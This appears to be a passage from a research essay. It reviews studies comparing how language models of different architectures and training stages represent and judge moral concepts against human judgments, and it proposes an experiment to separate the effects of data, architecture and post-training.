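Human brains share nearly the same architecture, so most of this variation between people probably comes from experience. Evidently, learners can share an architecture and still disagree this much. If a network's concept differs from a person's no more than two people's concepts differ from each other, architecture isn't needed to explain the gap. The variation between people is therefore a baseline for premise 4, though it doesn't limit how much further a very different architecture could move a concept.

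Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using software that represents each word by the words that appear near it in Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they took the 100 words most similar to "beautiful", translated them, and measured how well their similarities to "beautiful" correlated with the translations' similarities to "beau". Then they did the same starting from "beau". "Colourful" and "love" are very similar to "beautiful" (0.55 and 0.53), but their translations are much less similar to "beau" (0.22 and 0.32), which lowers the correlation.

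Two different collections of English text scored only 0.53 on average when the researchers compared them with each other. Across languages, the best-aligned words were numbers, units of time and names for close relatives, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. "Emotions and values" ranked in the lower third of 21 fields of meaning, but above clothing, farming and the house, so poor alignment is not limited to values. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best fields align because they have a tight internal structure. For example, "five" and "ten" are related in the same way in every language that counts in tens.

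Languages of similar cultures aligned better overall. This link was strongest for food and drink, and the researchers found no reliable link for emotion words. They also found no relationship between alignment and how concrete a word is. By contrast, Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones across 35 languages. If they are right, most value words should align less well than concrete words, because they are abstract.

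The scores for single words are rough. They correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, and at 0.60 for whole fields. Thompson and colleagues used the same algorithm for every language, so the differences they found came from the text and not from the learner.

### Moral concepts inside two architectures

The opposite comparison holds the text fixed and varies the network. For value concepts, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closest to this. It compares two small models from the Allen Institute for AI. One is an ordinary transformer, and the other is a *mixture of experts*, which sends every token through 8 of 64 alternative sub-networks in each layer.

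The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to a few basic concerns, here care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to tell sentences that involve it from neutral sentences on the same topic. Each classifier defines a direction in the model's activity. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of the ordinary model and 0.22 to 0.29 across those of the mixture-of-experts model. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, the average was 0.01 in the one model and layer tested. In both models, care and sanctity grouped together more often than any other pair.

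This favours natural abstraction, since changing the architecture made little difference. But the change was modest, because both models are transformers, and their training texts were comparable rather than identical. The sentences were clear cases written by another language model. Two models could also have the same angles between their moral directions and still differ in which acts they classify as unfair. Reblitz-Richardson adds that the six directions might share an emotional charge rather than anything specifically moral.

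Dilemmas were a harder test. One set care against authority by describing a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. The directions for a dilemma's two concerns together accounted for about 12 percent of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for two unrelated concerns. Two models that agree about care and about authority may therefore disagree when those concerns conflict. Some of the other 88 percent is probably noise, because each dilemma direction came from only 16 pairs of sentences.

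### Clear cases and disputed ones

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label from human annotators on standard moral questions 88 to 89 percent of the time.

Language models also agree with one another on most cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of them. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.78 overall but only 0.08 on the other 21 scenarios. The 0.08 is low partly because Madur chose those 21 for the models' disagreement. When the models reasoned before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on the 21 rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But cases chosen for disagreement tend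 to show less of it when measured again, and agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

A better test sorts the cases by how evenly people split on them, not by the models' own answers. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 human verdicts on each. They asked each model for the same number of verdicts, then compared the share of human verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's verdicts that did. For OpenAI's models, the average gap was 0.25, and it rose to 0.34 where people were most evenly split.

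That rise is weaker evidence of a different concept than it seems, because a model that always gave the majority's verdict would also show it. Its gap would be 0.05 where 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 where 55 percent do, as would the gap for one sensible person who answered the same question 32 times. A panel that drew its answers from many models provides stronger evidence. If the models had split as people do, the panel should have matched people well on the disputed dilemmas, but its gap there was still about 0.3. The models seem to lean the same way on many cases that divide people, usually towards "acceptable".

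Models and people also give different reasons for their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common types were the same for both, but the top ten made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and 35 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and under 6 percent of people's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* likewise finds that models and annotators who choose the same label often justify it on different moral grounds. If the stated reasons determine the verdicts, people and models resemble the two learners in the forest, who agreed about every photograph for different reasons. But both people and models can justify a verdict after reaching it, so their stated reasons might not have determined it.

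In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement by generating more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, many reworded to push the model towards one side. They then scored how strongly twelve models favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000. These counts are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, and twelve models make 66 pairs that could differ.

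A smaller part of the study comes closer to measuring a concept's boundary. Three models read OpenAI's published rules for its models and judged whether each of 5,000 answers complied. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of the answers. In one case, two models disagreed about what counts as factual. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehood in it, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that leaving out established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy.

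### Shared text or shared post-training

Companies first train a model to predict text. Then, in *post-training*, they use examples, ratings and written principles to train it to behave as they want. Agreement or disagreement between finished models could come from either stage.

Several findings link the differences to post-training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models from the same company tended to favour the same values. Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Gemini models prioritised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok prioritised efficiency. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that companies' models weight the moral foundations differently, and that more capable models differ more from its human baseline. It suggests that post-training is the cause but doesn't test this, and its samples of questions and answers are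 small.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. In the base version of Llama, sparse autoencoder features matched fairness and loyalty most strongly. In the post-trained version, they matched care and sanctity most strongly, the same order as in Alibaba's Qwen models. Post-training can therefore make models from different companies more alike as well as less alike. The families still differed in where moral features were strongest, which was in the middle layers of Llama and near the first and last layers of Qwen. Because autoencoder dictionaries vary from run to run, Llama's reordering would be more convincing if it appeared with several dictionaries.

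Some agreement between models may also arise because their answers stay close to the average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares models' descriptions of many national cultures with survey data on six dimensions. The models' scores for different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, while the survey scores were much further apart. Two models could match closely on such a test because both understated the same differences between countries.

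Reblitz-Richardson's two models had no post-training, so their similarity must come from their training text, the transformer design or both. None of these studies compares the verdicts of several base models given the same post-training, or of one base model given different kinds, so it is unknown how much of the agreement comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

### How stable the measurements are

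All these comparisons assume that a model's answers reveal something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models with 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Individuals differ more than country averages do, so 0.114 is an easy threshold to exceed, but many claims about models' cultural values depend on differences of about that size.

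Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mantas Mazeika and others that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale that forced a choice. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. They take this as a warning that the ranking depends partly on how the question is posed. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no such preference, because a person with a slight bias would also choose a neutral option if offered one.

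Moral verdicts have the same weakness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum for four models.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None, same question asked again | 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed |
| A trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5 percent changed |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3 percent changed |
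| The task set out in a different structured format | 32.4 percent differed |

The last row comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which probably contains more awkward cases than the forum does. Models changed their verdicts most often on ambiguous dilemmas, especially those where they had blamed nobody. So if two models disagree about a fifth of cases under one prompt, each may change its own verdicts at least as often when the prompt changes. To compare the models' concepts, researchers have to ask in several formats and subtract each model's disagreement with itself from the disagreement between models.

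A model may also have no single set of values to measure. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment by Rozen and others in which models showed a coherent, humanlike pattern of values only when the prompt gave them a personality. A model trained to predict many people's writing would plausibly contain many people's concepts of fairness, and the prompt would select among them.

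### Common words and hard cases

Defenders of natural abstraction can point out that value words are common in text, and Reblitz-Richardson's results support them. The classifiers for the six concerns performed at chance before training but reached 87 percent accuracy after 2,000 training steps and 97 percent after 5,000, which is early in the model's training. Everyday disputes are also common in text. Russo and colleagues found 22,451 posts and 684,360 direct replies in six months of one forum.

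The first part of premise 5 is therefore wrong as a claim about words, and also about most quarrels over weddings, money and housework. But having many examples of a dispute doesn't give a learner a boundary. If half the replies to some kind of case blame the narrator and half don't, an ideal predictor learns that people are split. More replies make its estimate of the split more precise but don't produce a verdict. A chatbot that has to give a verdict must get it from elsewhere, such as its post-training or the wording of the prompt. When a case has no precedent, the text also lacks the replies needed to estimate a split.

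These studies mostly measure whether people disagree about a case, which is separate from whether the case is rare. The trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, divides people but is one of the most discussed cases in ethics. A form of torture that nobody has ever described would be new to every model, but nearly everyone would call it cruel. So the finding that models agree less with people on disputed cases doesn't show that they agree less on rare ones.

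### An experiment that separates the causes

None of these studies holds the data fixed, varies the architecture, and compares the boundaries of value concepts at several levels of rarity. Such an experiment could use models of about a billion parameters.

The researchers would train three architectures, such as an ordinary transformer, a mixture of experts and a recurrent network, on the same text in the same order. Each would need several random seeds, and every run would stop at the same loss. To control rarity, they would choose certain kinds of case, such as withholding a treat from a child, and delete passages about them until 10,000, 100, 10 or none remained. Deletion is better than finding rare cases, because naturally rare cases may also be stranger or more complicated. People would rate all the cases beforehand so that the test set included each of these combinations.

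| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the text | Kicking a dog for fun | Skipping a sister's wedding |
| Rare or absent | A newly invented torture | Deleting one of two identical uploaded people |

To find a boundary, the test would vary each case by degrees, for example from a treat withheld for a minute to one withheld for a year, and record where a model begins to call it cruel. Concepts such as "heavy" or "liquid", matched for frequency, would show whether values are special. Every question would come in several formats. The main result at rarity r would be

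$$\Delta(r)=P(\text{two architectures disagree}\mid r)-P(\text{two seeds of one architecture disagree}\mid r).$$

With 400 independent cases at each level, the sampling error on a disagreement rate of 20 percent would be about 2 percentage points. If Δ grows as cases get rarer, architecture affects how models judge cases that the data don't settle, as premises 2 to 4 together predict. If both disagreement rates grow and Δ stays near zero, the data still underdetermine the concept, but random variation in training matters more than architecture. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that both rates stay low for any concept that the remaining text determines indirectly, even when all the passages selected for deletion have been removed.

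The researchers could then give some copies of every model the same post-training and other copies different kinds, to see how much of the agreement each stage of training produces. People could judge the same cases, but the researchers can't hold people's past experience fixed, so the experiment would reveal more about how networks differ from each other than about how they differ from brains.
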